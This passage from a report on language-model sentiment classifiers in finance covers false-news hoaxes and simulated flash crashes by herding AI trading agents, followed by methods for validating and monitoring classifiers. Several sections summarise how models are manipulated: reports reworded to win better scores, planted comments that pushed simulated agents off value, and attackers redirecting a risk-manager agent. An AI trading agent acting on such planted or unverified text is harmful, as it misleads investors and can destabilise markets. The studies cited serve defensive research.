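Sceptics reply that professional traders don't rely on random posts but buy news from vendors that know their sources, and an outsider cannot simply add a headline. For licensed newswires this is a good argument. Kirtac's strategy and RavenPack's scores rely on such feeds, and Rizvani and colleagues themselves think tampering inside a news vendor is unlikely. In their survey of 27 finance professionals, 16 said data providers prepare the news for their models. Wang and Saxena exclude hacked news agencies from their study, so their 62% result is weak evidence about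 a system that reads only a newswire.

False reports can still come from a trusted source if the channel is not secure. In 2013, a false report of explosions at the White House appeared on the Associated Press's Twitter account, which anyone could read without a licence. Firms that score social media posts, even those from famous accounts, face this risk in a way that subscribers to the agency's wire do not.

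The sceptics' argument fails for systems that read social media, investor forums or web pages, where anyone can publish. It also fails when a firm buys a licensed feed but lets its model search the web for background, because the search can return a false story that the vendor never carried. Private investors are probably the most exposed. According to Wang and Saxena, the broker Robinhood began letting customers connect outside AI agents to their accounts in 2026, and other brokers have followed. Customers choose what these agents read, and many will choose free sources.

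Even a secure feed does not protect against companies that word their reports to get better scores from classifiers, because those reports are genuine and arrive unaltered through official channels. A firm that uses the classifier can reduce this effect by relying less on tone and more on figures and events, which a company cannot change by rewording.

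## What happens when many traders' models read the same news?

When one fund's classifier misclassifies a headline, the fund loses money and the share price hardly changes. But if hundreds of traders use the same model, or models that make similar mistakes, their orders go in the same direction at about the same time and can move the price. If the price falls, some of the models may react by selling more.

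### How similar errors add up

If traders' mistakes are unrelated, some wrongly buy while others wrongly sell, and the effects largely cancel out. The average deviation of N traders from the right trade has a variance of

(1 − ρ) × σ² / N + ρ × σ²,

where σ² is the variance of one trader's deviations and ρ is the average correlation between two traders' deviations. The first term shrinks towards zero as more traders join, but the second stays the same.

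In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) gave seven language models the same 64 invented market situations. They then removed the part of each decision that responded to the gap between the price and the share's true value. The variance of what remained was 0.021 for one model, and averaging across more models could not reduce it below 0.010. The correlation between models, ρ, is therefore 0.010 / 0.021 ≈ 0.48, so averaging the seven models reduces the variance only as much as averaging 7 / (1 + 6 × 0.48) ≈ 1.8 independent ones.

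More capable models behaved more alike, but this trend is less certain than its significance test suggests, because the 21 pairs come from only seven models. Whether two models came from the same company made no clear difference. Some of the deviations may reflect sensible caution rather than mistakes.

A shared news feed also makes the orders arrive at about the same time. Every subscriber gets the story within the same second, and programs of the same design take about equally long to decide.

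The price then feeds back into the models, as market data and through the news. *Track or Follow?* (2026) found that 72% of web news items about earnings appeared after the company's own filing, and that articles by outside contributors often reported the price move itself. A model's scores for news items correlated at 0.119 with the price reaction to the event, but at only 0.023 with the price move after the item was published. A headline like "Norvale shares plunge" may therefore contain nothing new, but a classifier will still score it as bad news. The study does not show how many traders sell on such headlines.

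### Four false reports

The best-documented case is Emulex, a Californian technology company. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC, 2000), 23-year-old Mark Jakob was losing money on a bet that its shares would fall. He e-mailed a false press release to his former employer, the distribution company Internet Wire, which published it at 09:30 New York time on 25 August 2000. According to the release, the SEC was investigating Emulex's accounts, the chief executive had resigned, and a reported profit would become a loss.

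The share price fell by about a tenth over the next 43 minutes as the release spread through websites and message boards (Arthur W. Page Society, 2023). At 10:13 a news service repeated the story in a headline. In the following 16 minutes, 2.3 million shares changed hands and the price fell from $103.94 to $43.00, cutting the company's market value by $2.2 billion. Nasdaq halted trading at 10:29, and the shares closed that day at $105.75. Jakob made over $241,000 from the fall and the recovery. He was sentenced to 44 months in prison, according to the SEC's *Defendant in Emulex Hoax Sentenced* (2001).

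People played a large part in spreading the release. According to the Museum of Hoaxes' *The Emulex Hoax*, Internet Wire's night staff did not check it properly, and staff at other agencies could not reach anyone at Emulex because it was still early morning in California. The SEC's account does not mention automated readers. The text had been public since 09:30, but most of the fall came after the news service's headline, so the service's reputation seems to have mattered more than the text.

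In April 2013, hackers posted a false tweet about explosions at the White House from the Associated Press's account. According to Wang and Saxena's *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026), US shares lost $136 billion in value within minutes, then recovered almost as quickly. Wang and Saxena blame automated systems that acted on one unverified headline. That is plausible, because even a simple keyword program can react to "explosion" and "White House", but they give no trading data to distinguish automated sales from those made by hand.

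In May 2023, Twitter accounts that looked verified spread a false report of an explosion near the Pentagon, with a fake picture. The S&P 500 dipped by about 0.3% and recovered within minutes. A dip this small and brief gives little evidence of who was selling.

The fourth report, from April 2025, was a positive headline claiming that the US president was considering a 90-day pause in new import tariffs. It seems to have started as a garbled account of a television interview with an adviser, and it spread from social media to the news channel CNBC. The S&P 500 rose by several percent within minutes and lost most of the gain when the White House denied the story. People had repeated the claim on air, and a keyword program could have interpreted the headline as easily as a language model, so the episode is not clear evidence about the role of either.

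### A simulated crash

Wang and Saxena tested what might happen if language models made trading decisions. They first gave three models, GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash, a position of 300 shares and recent prices. In half the cases they added an unsourced report that the SEC was investigating the company's accounts. DeepSeek and Gemini sold in every case that included the report, and Luna sold in 77% of them. When the models sold, they sold all or nearly all of the shares.

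The models differed more when only the price changed. Luna did not trade at all. DeepSeek usually sold after a large fall if its position was already losing money. Gemini often bought after a fall if it had just acquired the shares, but sometimes sold if it was losing money.

Wang and Saxena then simulated a market in one share worth $100, with up to 800 agents that each held 300 shares and made decisions using the measured probabilities. Each agent decided once every four minutes, the time a popular open-source trading system took in their tests. Other simulated traders bought whenever the price was below $100, and bought more the further it fell.

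The fake headline alone lowered the price by 0.1%. With 200 DeepSeek agents, it caused a flash crash, which Wang and Saxena define as a fall of at least 5%, in 92% of runs. With 300 or more agents of any of the three models, it caused one in every run.

They also tested two shocks without false news. In one, a seller gradually sold 120,000 shares. In the other, a seller sold 220,000 shares in five minutes, which caused a crash about as deep as the "flash crash" in US shares in 2010. The table shows how far below $100 the price fell at its lowest point, on average, with 400 DeepSeek agents.

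| Control | Fake headline (%) | Gradual selling (%) | 2010-sized crash (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agents in the market | 0.1 | 2.6 | 9.2 |
| Agents without controls | 9.6 | 6.7 | 17.3 |
| Exchange's trading pause | 8.2 | 6.7 | 12.9 |
| Freeze on orders after a sudden fall | 1.1 | 2.6 | 9.2 |
| Limit on each agent's loss | 3.6 | 3.3 | 9.2 |
| Second source required for news | 0.1 | 6.7 | 17.3 |

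The exchange's trading pause copies a US rule for large shares. The price may not move more than 5% from its average over the previous five minutes, and trading stops for five minutes if the price stays at that limit for 15 seconds. The pause never started in 300 runs with the headline, because the agents' orders arrived over four minutes and the average fell along with the price.

The freeze and the loss limit are fixed rules that don't use the language model. Together they removed the crashes after the headline and the extra falls after the other two shocks. The loss limit stops an agent from trading but does not sell its shares. When Wang and Saxena replaced it with a rule that sold an agent's shares after a 3% loss, 400 of 450 shocks ended with the price down by more than half, because each sale pushed other agents past their own limits.

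A drawback of the freeze is that it also halted agents when there was no shock, an average of 0.6 times an hour for 400 DeepSeek agents and 2.4 times an hour for Gemini agents. These results seem to assume that every agent has the control, but in a real market a firm can stop only its own orders.

### Which assumptions cause the crash?

The simulated traders who buy below $100 buy 80 shares a second for each dollar that the price is too low. If agents sell at a steady rate, the price stops falling when these purchases match the sales:

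fall in dollars ≈ shares sold per second / 80.

This simple rule reproduces the two shocks without agents. Selling 120,000 shares over ten minutes, or 200 a second, gives a fall of 2.5%, compared with 2.6% in the simulation. Selling 220,000 in five minutes gives 9.2%, the same as in the simulation. The headline reaches about 373 of the 400 agents, and they sell 112,000 shares in four minutes. For these sales the rule gives a fall of 5.8%, but the simulated fall was 9.6% because some orders arrive in bunches and each sale moves the price more when the market is volatile.

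The crash therefore depends less on how much the agents sell than on how quickly they sell and how many traders buy from them. Wang and Saxena varied these assumptions, and the table shows the percentage of runs with the fake headline that ended in a crash.

| Change to the simulation | 200 agents (%) | 400 agents (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93 | 100 |
| Three different models | 92 | 100 |
| Five types of investor, such as savers and day traders | 4 | 100 |
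| Four smaller orders in place of one | 0 | 100 |
| Twice as much buying below $100 | 0 | 100 |
| Agents decide at different intervals, from one to ten minutes | 0 | 13 |

Mixing the three models made almost no difference, because all three sell on this headline. Having agents decide at different times helped most, but 600 agents still crashed the market in 97% of runs.

The simulation tested each change separately, but real traders probably differ in all these ways at once. If the sales took ten minutes and twice as many traders bought the dip, the rule above would give a fall of only about 1.2%. The simulation shows that such a crash is possible, but not that it is likely.

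In a market five times as deep, with 1,500 agents, the headline still caused a crash in every run. Wang and Saxena point out that 1,500 is about 1% of the more than 150,000 accounts with AI agents that Robinhood had reported by September 2026. But each of the 1,500 would have to hold about $30,000 of the same share and follow the same model. In the original market, selling $12 million of shares in ten minutes lowers the price by 2.6%, which is typical of a thinly traded share, so a crash of this kind is more plausible in a small company's shares than in Apple's.

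The models also could not check the story. They had to choose whether to buy, sell or hold from one headline and some prices, while many real agents can search for confirmation.

### Do different models make the same mistake?

Cheng and colleagues found that models from different companies often disagree about ordinary headlines. Wang and Saxena's results suggest that such models disagree less about plausible bad news. When Wang and Saxena replayed the Emulex press release with another company's name, all three models sold everything in every run.

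The models disagreed on more spectacular stories. DeepSeek sold on the Associated Press tweet 99% of the time and Gemini 96%, and both sold at nearly the same rates on the Pentagon report. Luna held its shares in 318 of 324 decisions on these two stories, usually because the story was unconfirmed. The tweet had no effect on a simulated market in which every agent used Luna. But someone who wants to move a price can choose the kind of story that all the models accept.

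Some apparent caution comes only from remembering a past hoax, which would not help with a new one. Wang and Saxena had replaced "Barack Obama" with "the President" in the tweet. With the original name, Gemini sold only 28% of the time, and most of its other replies mentioned the 2013 hack or called the story a hoax.

Disagreement between models also protects the market only if traders use different models. Cheng and colleagues cite 2025 figures in which ChatGPT had 59.7% of US chatbot use and Microsoft Copilot, which also ran on OpenAI's models, had 14.4%. These figures cover all users, and traders may choose differently.

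Other experiments have had mixed results. Ren and colleagues describe tests at the Federal Reserve in which language-model agents copied each other less than people did and relied mostly on their own information. They also describe TwinMarket, a simulation with up to 1,000 agents in which optimism spread from agent to agent and produced price bubbles.

### Faster reading and more accurate prices

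The main counterargument is that traders who read news quickly make prices more accurate. If Norvale reports a smaller loss, its shares should be worth more at once, and every program that buys within seconds helps the price reach its new value sooner. The shrinking profits that Lopez-Lira and Tang found are consistent with this.

Ross and colleagues tested the argument in a simulated market where a share's true value jumped from $100 to $120 and later fell to $90. They gradually replaced traders who bought and sold at random with language models. The more traders they replaced, the closer the price stayed to the true value, whichever of the three models they used.

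The result reversed when every agent also received eight comments claiming that the stated value was 25% to 30% too high. With only language models in the market, the average gap between price and value was then five to seven times as large as with only random traders. Claude Sonnet 4.6 traded in the right direction 42% of the time, compared with 100% when the comments were neutral.

The comments were an extreme test, because they all contained the same instruction to trade on the lower value. The favourable result is also partly due to the test's design, since the agents were told what the share was worth and could stop buying when the price reached that value.

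Wang and Saxena's agents had no such figure, which probably explains much of the difference between the two studies. When the simulated share really lost 8% of its value, 400 agents without controls pushed the price 9.6% to 11.1% below the new value. A sentiment score is closer to this case, because it gives the direction of the news but not how far the price should move. Fast reading should make prices more accurate when the fast readers, or enough other traders, also estimate the size of the effect.

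### What officials are worried about

Reuters' *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026) reports that the Bank's tests will focus on herding that could make a sell-off worse. In the speech *Agents of change* (2026), Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, warned that agents that respond alike to the same triggers could amplify volatility. Breeden also raised the idea of a market-wide kill switch, which would limit or stop trading if faulty models caused a collapse.

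The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (July 2026) finds that trading firms use more autonomous AI systems mainly for research, coding and other lower-risk work. It does not describe correlated behaviour as a present danger, but expects the risk to grow if firms start to rely on these systems for trading decisions. The Bank of England and the Bank for International Settlements are running Project Logos, a simulated market where central banks can observe how language models behave as portfolio managers.

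In the United States, the concern is about private investors. On 23 June 2026, Foster and Sherman (2026) and other House Democrats sent the SEC 13 questions about brokers that let customers connect AI agents to their accounts. They asked whether agents trained on similar data could cause herding and whether agents could act on false information or social media rumours, and requested answers by 31 July. *Why Is the SEC So Silent About Agentic Trading?* (elmerdata.ai, 2026), a blog post, reported no public reply as of 13 August.

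The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, listed increased market correlation as a risk in a June 2026 consultation paper, according to Investment Executive's *Go ahead, embrace AI, responsibly*. The paper proposed 12 practices for financial firms, which the Financial Stability Board (2026) says are not an international standard. Lai (2026) reports in *FSB releases guidance for responsible AI adoption* that the final version came out in October.

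Such practices apply to one firm at a time, but herding shows up only across firms. Insurance Journal's *AI’s Growth Leaves Financial Regulators Struggling to Catch Up* (2025) reports that in 2025 the Board listed market correlations among the risks hardest to monitor, partly because regulators have too little data. Researchers also lack data. Ren and colleagues found no study that recorded how different firms' agents act together in a live market.

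## How can a firm test a classifier before using it?

Before a classifier's scores influence any trade or loan, people who did not build it should check whether it is good enough for the job. Banks call this validation. The steps below start with those that take the least work, which can rule out a bad classifier before the firm runs a long trading simulation.

### State the use and the cost of each error

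Payzun, Demirtaş and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Not Validation*, advise firms to define a correct, an acceptable and an unsafe answer before they choose any metric. The definition depends on the use, as an invented example shows. People have labelled 1,000 headlines, 130 as negative, 620 as neutral and 250 as positive. Two classifiers, A and B, then label the same headlines:

| People's label | A: negative | A: neutral | A: positive | B: negative | B: neutral | B: positive |
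|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative (130) | 85 | 5 | 40 | 112 | 16 | 2 |
| Neutral (620) | 5 | 600 | 15 | 10 | 586 | 24 |
| Positive (250) | 0 | 15 | 235 | 1 | 27 | 222 |

Classifiers A and B each make 80 errors, so both are 92% accurate. But A labels 40 negative headlines as positive, which is 31% of all the negative headlines, while B does this with only two. Macro F1 barely reflects this difference (0.87 for A and 0.91 for B), but the full table, known as a confusion table, shows it clearly.

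Suppose a fund buys on positive labels and shorts on negative ones. A trade in the right direction earns $100, one in the wrong direction loses $100, a trade on a neutral headline earns nothing, and every trade costs $10. Real headlines move prices far less reliably, but the comparison still holds:

- profit with A = 320 × $100 − 40 × $100 − 380 × $10 = $24,200
- profit with B = 334 × $100 − 3 × $100 − 371 × $10 = $29,390

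A bank that flags borrowers with negative headlines would instead count missed stories and false alarms. Classifier A would miss 45 of the 130 negative stories and raise 5 false alarms, while B would miss 18 and raise 11.

The firm should write down its pass marks before it sees any results, for example that the classifier may read at most 3% of bad news as good. The amount of testing can depend on the use. *Model Risk Management for Generative AI In Financial Institutions* (Bhattacharyya, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes a risk rating that sets the minimum amount of testing, based on how much the business relies on the model, what an error would cost, how complex the model is and how easily the bank can control it.

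### Check where the labels came from

For any labelled test set, the firm needs to know who labelled the texts, what question they answered, whether the classifier was trained on any of the texts, and what happened to the texts on which people disagreed. On the PhraseBank, FinBERT scored about eight points higher when Karaoglu and Gowda left out the disputed sentences. A firm that drops disputed headlines from its own test set will likewise overstate how well its classifier performs.

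If the firm labels its own texts, two people should work independently on at least some of them. Their raw agreement overstates how well they agree, because two people who often answer "neutral" will frequently match by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance).

With the class shares in the example, two annotators would agree on 0.13² + 0.62² + 0.25² ≈ 46% of headlines by chance. If they agree on 85%, their kappa is (0.85 − 0.46) / (1 − 0.46) ≈ 0.72.

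Wrong labels also limit the score a classifier can reach. If 5% are wrong, a perfect classifier scores 95%. Rereading only the headlines where the classifier and the label disagree would find some of the wrong labels, but every correction would raise the classifier's score, so the reviewer should also reread a sample of the headlines where they agree.

### Use the firm's own recent texts

A public benchmark tests a classifier on texts that may differ from those the firm will use it on. Bakkar, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021), in *Software validation and artificial intelligence in finance*, warn that a model is unlikely to do well in live use if the live data differ from its training or test data. The firm should therefore test the classifier on a random sample from the feed it will read, after applying the same filters for repeated stories and for texts that mention multiple companies.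 The texts should be newer than the classifier, so that it cannot have seen them in training.

Even then, the same event can appear on both sides of the dividing date. Kirtac therefore compares each test article with articles about the same company from the previous 20 trading days, and removes it from the test data if an earlier part of the data contains a near copy.

Long texts need their own test because many classifiers cut them off. FinBERT processes at most 512 tokens. About 6.4% of the news items in Kirtac's data are longer than that, and these are more often regulatory and legal articles than earnings headlines. A test on headlines alone would not show what happens when the bad news is in the part that is cut off.

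### How many texts are enough?

An accuracy measured on a sample is only an estimate. The margin of error at the usual 95% level is

±1.96 × √(accuracy × (1 − accuracy) / number of texts).

If a classifier is 92% accurate on 500 test texts, the margin of error is ±2.4 percentage points, so its true accuracy could easily be 90% or 94%. With 1,000 texts, the margin is ±1.7 points.

The margin of error is much wider for the errors that matter most, because bad news is rare. Classifier A found 85 of the 130 negative headlines, or 65%, but with only 130 cases the margin is about ±8 points. Narrowing it to ±3 would take nearly 1,000 negative headlines, which would require a random sample of about 7,400 headlines. A firm can label fewer by taking extra headlines from a group where bad news is common, such as those that at least one of several classifiers marks as negative, and then weighting the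 results to match the real mix.

The formula assumes that the texts are independent. If 500 headlines cover only 250 events, each reported by two agencies, and the classifier tends to get both versions right or both wrong, the margin is closer to ±3.4 points than ±2.4.

### Report the results by group

A good average can hide a group of texts on which the classifier does poorly. Suppose 900 of the 1,000 headlines are in English and 100 are in German. If accuracy is 94% on the English headlines and 74% on the German ones, overall accuracy is still 92%. A bank with German borrowers would need to know the accuracy on German headlines as well as the overall figure.

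A firm can first split the test results by class. In Bisharat and Hean's tests, the Loughran-McDonald word list had an F1 score of 75.8% on neutral sentences, but only 45.9% on positive ones and 32.1% on negative ones. The firm can then split the results by sentence type, company size and language. Keyword lists are a quick way to sort sentences by type. Bisharat and Hean used 27 negation words, 22 uncertainty words and 27 financial jargon words, but nobody checked by hand whether the lists sorted the sentences correctly.

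Bhattacharyya and colleagues suggest a way to find weaknesses that nobody thought to test for. A language model converts each text into numbers that represent its meaning, a program groups similar texts, and the validator measures accuracy within each group. This might reveal that the classifier does badly on news of share buybacks.

An accuracy of 85% measured on a group of only 50 texts has a margin of error of ±10 points, and if the firm tests 20 groups at the 5% significance level, about one will look unusually good or bad by chance. A poor result in one group is therefore a reason to label more texts of that kind before drawing any conclusion.

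### Paired-sentence tests

A random sample may contain few falling losses or denied rumours. A firm can test these directly by writing pairs of sentences and checking how the label changes from one to the other. *Metamorphic Testing for Evaluating Robustness of Sentiment Analysis Models* (2026) describes two kinds of pair, with film reviews as examples. In an invariance test, the meaning stays the same and so should the label. In a directional test, the meaning changes and the label should change with it. Financial pairs could look like this, with Halden as a second invented company:

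| Original | Changed version | Correct result |
|---|---|---|
| Norvale's net loss narrowed to 3 million from 8 million. | Norvale's net loss fell to 3 million from 8 million. | Both positive |
| Norvale's operating profit rose 10%. | Halden's operating profit rose 10%. | Both positive |
| Norvale's profit rose to 5.6 million from 5.1 million. | Norvale's profit was 5.6 million, compared with 5.1 million a year earlier. | Both positive |
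| Norvale's operating profit rose 10%. | Norvale's operating loss rose 10%. | Positive, then negative |
| Norvale expects to pay a dividend. | Norvale no longer expects to pay a dividend. | Positive, then negative |

The firm should report the two kinds of test separately, because a program that always answers "neutral" passes every test that requires only matching labels and fails every test that requires the label to reverse. Naming the correct labels in advance, as in the table, is also safer than checking only whether the label changed, as Cioboata and Bildea did.

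Cioboata and Bildea's method shows how a firm could produce pairs in bulk. They started with 657 sentences from three public datasets. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash selected 317 as suitable for reversal, then swapped the key term in each using a fixed list of opposites. The filter is needed because many sentences have no sensible opposite. They also tried two smaller models as filters. One, Qwen 2.5 7B, kept 96% of the sentences Gemini had accepted, but also 64% of those Gemini had rejected. About four in ten of the sentences Qwen kept were therefore unsuitable by Gemini's standard, and a classifier's failure on pairs made from them might not be a real error.

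People therefore need to check the pairs. *All That Glisters Is Not Gold* (2026), a benchmark for detecting financial misinformation, contains 1,826 pairs of original and altered paragraphs. A language model wrote the alterations, automatic rules limited how much it could change, and financial experts reviewed the results. Their agreement on whether a rewrite was valid was 93.7%, so even careful checking leaves some doubtful pairs.

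A firm can't use results from paired tests to estimate accuracy on live news, because it chose the sentences for their difficulty. The results also have sampling error. If a classifier passes all 100 pairs of one kind, its true failure rate on such pairs could still be as high as 3%.

### Company-level sentiment and calibration

If the firm trades shares, it should test whether the classifier can judge sentiment separately for each company in a headline. "Norvale has won a contract from its rival Halden" should be positive for Norvale and negative for Halden. Annotators label each headline once for every company it names, and the firm counts the classifier as correct on a headline only if it matches all the labels. If the classifier can't separate the companies, the firm must either exclude such headlines or choose another classifier.

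Calibration matters if the firm uses the probabilities, for example to size its trades. In this invented result, the 1,000 headlines from the first example fall into three bands:

| Average stated probability | Headlines | Actually correct | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 700 | 97% | 1 |
| 90% | 200 | 85% | 5 |
| 75% | 100 | 71% | 4 |

The firm should check calibration for each label separately, because a low total error can hide overconfidence on one label. The expected calibration error here is only 0.7 × 1 + 0.2 × 5 + 0.1 × 4 = 2.1 points, but just 235 of classifier A's 290 "positive" labels are correct, or 81%. If its average stated probability for those labels is 94%, it is overconfident on them by 13 points, and the more cautious probabilities on its other labels offset this in the total.

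Another common measure is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 or 0). Lower is better, and a program that always gives a probability of 50% scores 0.25. In Kirtac's test on price labels, LLaMA-3 scored 0.151, FinBERT 0.203 and the Loughran-McDonald word list 0.249, so the word list's probabilities were about as useful as always giving 50%. LLaMA-3's score is open to the same doubt as its accuracy in that test.

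### Backtest, then run in parallel

A firm that will trade on the scores also needs a backtest on dated news, with safeguards like OLIVIA's, the firm's own trading costs, and purchase prices from after the news came out. Kirtac proposes checks that deliberately spoil the signal, such as swapping the scores among companies on the same day or randomly flipping the rankings. The profit should disappear in both cases. If it doesn't, it comes from something other than the news, such as a programming error. A bank that wants early warnings would instead test whether past warnings came before the borrowers' problems, and how many were false alarms.

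The last test before real use is parallel running, which Bakkar and colleagues recommend for complex models. The new classifier scores live news while the old system or a person still makes the decisions, and the firm compares the two. This test avoids look-ahead bias because the outcomes don't exist yet when the classifier scores the news. It can also reveal late timestamps, wrong company matches and slow responses that a simulation on tidy archived data would miss.

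A parallel run gives little evidence about profit. Over three months, the standard error of an annualised Sharpe ratio is about 1/√0.25 = 2, so even a very good result could be luck. Accuracy can be measured much sooner, because a busy news feed supplies 500 headlines to label within days.

### Compare it with a word list

A firm should also run every test above on a word list and on a program that always answers "neutral". Bhattacharyya and colleagues ask validators to compare a complex model with a simpler method, to check that the gain justifies the added complexity. In Kirtac's measurements, the word list ran about 49 times as fast as LLaMA-3. It needed only an ordinary processor and 0.5 gigabytes of memory, while LLaMA-3 needed 54 gigabytes on specialised chips.

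When the choice is between two good classifiers, the difference may be too small to matter. A firm can check this with McNemar's test, which Bisharat and Hean also used:

χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c),

where b is the number of texts that only the first classifier got right and c the number that only the second got right. Suppose a new classifier corrects 30 of the old one's errors on 1,000 headlines but makes 20 new ones. It is one percentage point more accurate, but χ² is 10² / 50 = 2.0, below the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5% level. A firm would need a better reason than this to replace a system that it already understands.

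### Published validation procedures

In a primer published as a Bank of England staff working paper in October 2021, Bakkar and colleagues point out that engineers test ordinary software against written requirements, such as "reject a payment without an account number". A machine-learning model has no such list, because it learns its rules from data. They therefore recommend test data that represent the real use and include rare and extreme cases, checks on the training data, and regular stress tests. They also suggest that people keep making some of the decisions, so that the firm can compare the results. The primer expresses their views, not the Bank's policy. It predates ChatGPT, and its main examples are credit scoring and pricing. They note that no established validation method existed for data such as news and social media.

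Bhattacharyya and colleagues at the US bank Wells Fargo based their 2025 testing framework on US supervisory guidance from 2011, which regulators have since replaced. Developers test the model first, and a separate team then tests it again. That team reviews the design, including the choice of model, the quality of the labels and the prompt, and then the results, including accuracy, weak spots and the effect of small changes to the input. The framework focuses on models that write text, so its checks for invented facts and offensive language matter little for a classifier that returns one of three labels.

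Payzun and colleagues, of the Italian financial software and consulting company Prometeia, extend the testing to everything around the model, such as data feeds, software and the people who handle doubtful cases. They want the evidence to lead to approval, conditional approval or rejection, and want firms to repeat the relevant tests whenever the model, prompt or another component changes. They caution against using language models to grade other models' answers without human checks. They draw on experience at financial institutions but publish no measurements. None of the three frameworks comes with evidence that firms using it have fewer failures.

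Firms can also buy validation software. *Sentiment analysis of financial data using a large language model (LLM)*, a guide from the vendor ValidMind, shows how to test a prompted sentiment classifier. The steps are to connect OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to a public dataset of labelled financial sentences, run a set of tests and save the results as documentation. The guide mentions tests of the prompt, and ValidMind's library lists seven, including tests for clarity, specificity and robustness. The library also lists a confusion table, calibration curves and a search for weak spots, but the guide does not specify which of these the sentiment template runs.

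The kit saves work on documentation and standard metrics but leaves the harder parts of testing to the firm. The sample prompt is for the sentiment of a sentence and does not name a company, so it does not test company-level sentiment. The example data are public, so GPT-3.5 may have been trained on them. From their names, none of the listed tests appears to check scores against share prices or reverse the meaning of a sentence.

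### What a firm cannot test well

*Undisclosed training data.* Makers of large models rarely publish what they trained on. Meta gives only cutoff dates for the LLaMA-3 family, March 2023 for the 8-billion-parameter model and December 2023 for the 70-billion-parameter model. Kirtac used the later date for safety, but acknowledges that a stated cutoff date cannot prove that a model never saw a particular document. The best defence is to test on texts published after the model's release, or on sentences that the firm wrote and never published. Using only texts from after the release leaves a short period for a backtest, and that period starts again with every new model version.

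A firm that buys scores usually cannot run its own sentences through the vendor's program. It can still label a sample of the headlines that the vendor has scored and build a confusion table. It can also compare the scores for two news agencies' reports of the same event. These should be close, and large gaps show how much the wording matters. For the backtest, the firm needs the scores as subscribers received them at the time. Before signing a contract, it can also ask the vendor to score a file of test sentences. It should use that file only once, because the vendor could train on it afterwards. If the vendor refuses, the firm cannot test whether the scores change when a sentence's meaning is reversed, though the refusal doesn't prove that the scores are bad.

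Bisharat and Hean describe sentiment as impossible to observe directly. Annotators' labels and price moves are imperfect substitutes, and they often conflict. If two careful annotators agree on only 85% of a firm's headlines, the firm has little reason to prefer a classifier that matches one of them 88% of the time over one that matches 86%. It can still rank classifiers by errors that nobody disputes, such as labeling a bankruptcy as good news.

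## How can a classifier be monitored and stopped once it is in use?

Once a classifier is in use, nobody labels most of the headlines it scores, so its errors are hard to see. A fund's profits are too noisy to reveal them quickly. If a strategy with a yearly Sharpe ratio of 1.5 stopped working, the fund would need about (1.96/1.5)² ≈ 1.7 years of results to be reasonably sure of it, because the standard error of the measured ratio is about 1/√years. Losses can also come from rising trading costs, a price shock unrelated to the news, or competitors who trade on the same news sooner.

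Errors don't always cause losses either. Ren and colleagues describe an experiment in which attackers manipulated the risk manager in a team of trading agents. The attackers changed its decision on more than 95% of the days when an attack was possible, but the median loss from a successful attack was zero. A firm that investigates only after a loss would miss at least half of these successful attacks.

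Firms therefore need signals that don't depend on profit. Each of these misses something:

| Signal | How soon it reacts | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Mix of labels | Within a day | Errors that cancel out |
| Vocabulary of the news | Days to weeks | Familiar words that now move prices differently |
| Disagreement with a second model | At once | Errors that both models make |
| Monthly sample labelled by people | Two to eight weeks | Rare errors, and changes in how prices react |
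| Link between scores and later returns | Many months | The cause of the change |

### The mix of labels

Banks use the population stability index (PSI) to check whether today's borrowers resemble those for whom they built a credit model. It works equally well for the share of headlines that get each label:

PSI = Σ (live share − expected share) × ln(live share / expected share).

The expected shares should be those that the classifier itself produced during validation. In this invented example, the live shares come from one day's news:

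| Label | Expected share | Live share | Contribution to the index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 13% | 25% | 0.12 × ln(0.25/0.13) = 0.0785 |
| Positive | 25% | 20% | −0.05 × ln(0.20/0.25) = 0.0112 |
| Neutral | 62% | 55% | −0.07 × ln(0.55/0.62) = 0.0084 |

The index totals about 0.098, just under the usual alert level of 0.1, although the share of negative labels has nearly doubled. A fund that buys on positive labels and shorts on negative ones would have gone from 250 purchases and 130 short sales per 1,000 headlines to 200 purchases and 250 short sales. Its overall bet would have switched from rising prices to falling ones.

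The alert levels have little basis. *The Population Resemblance Statistic* (Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues, 2023) traces them to a 1994 book on credit scoring by Lewis. Lewis treated a value below 0.10 as no cause for action and one above 0.25 as a possible reason to rebuild the model, whatever the sample size. When nothing has changed, the index multiplied by the number of independent headlines follows a chi-square distribution, which for three labels exceeds 5.99 only 5% of the time. A value of 0.098 is therefore higher than chance would usually produce with about 61 or more headlines. With 1,000 headlines, chance would produce a value above 0.006 only 5% of the time.

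Lowering the alert level to 0.006 would not help, because the mix of news changes all the time, for example when companies report earnings. Potgieter and colleagues propose that firms instead decide how large a shift they can tolerate in any one class, such as five percentage points, and test whether the true shift is larger. In the example, the negative share has moved by 12 points, with a standard error of about 1.4, so the shift is clearly larger than five points.

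An alert based on the mix of labels cannot detect errors that cancel out, whatever its threshold. In the validation example, classifier A labelled 40 of 130 negative headlines as positive. If a perfect classifier began making the same errors as classifier A overnight, the index would rise only to 0.02.

The index also can't show whether the news or the classifier has changed. A recession would increase the number of headlines classified as negative, but so would a faulty update that made the classifier misread neutral headlines. To tell the two apart, the firm can rescore a fixed set of old headlines every day. If their scores change by more than the usual variation between runs, the classifier has changed.

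If the scores don't change, people can label 50 of the new headlines that the classifier marked negative. If bad news still makes up 13% of headlines but the classifier marks 25% as negative, at most 13/25 = 52% of its negative labels can be right. If about 90% of its negative labels were right in validation, the drop would be clear even in a sample of 50.

Firms can also track a classifier's average confidence, which requires no labels, but it may understate a fall in accuracy. Bansal and Gangwani (2025), in *Zero-Training Temporal Drift Detection for Transformer Sentiment Models*, tested three general sentiment classifiers on 12,279 labelled social media posts about the Covid-19 pandemic and the 2020 US election. Accuracy fell by up to 23.4% in the pandemic data, while confidence fell by at most 13.1%. The study did not test the classifiers on financial news. The pandemic data average only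 about 25 tweets a day, so if the largest falls come from single days, chance explains part of them.

### Vocabulary and market periods

New topics bring new words, and Aigner notes that FinBERT needs retraining when financial language shifts. One way to measure the shift is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which compares how often each word occurs in two sets of texts:

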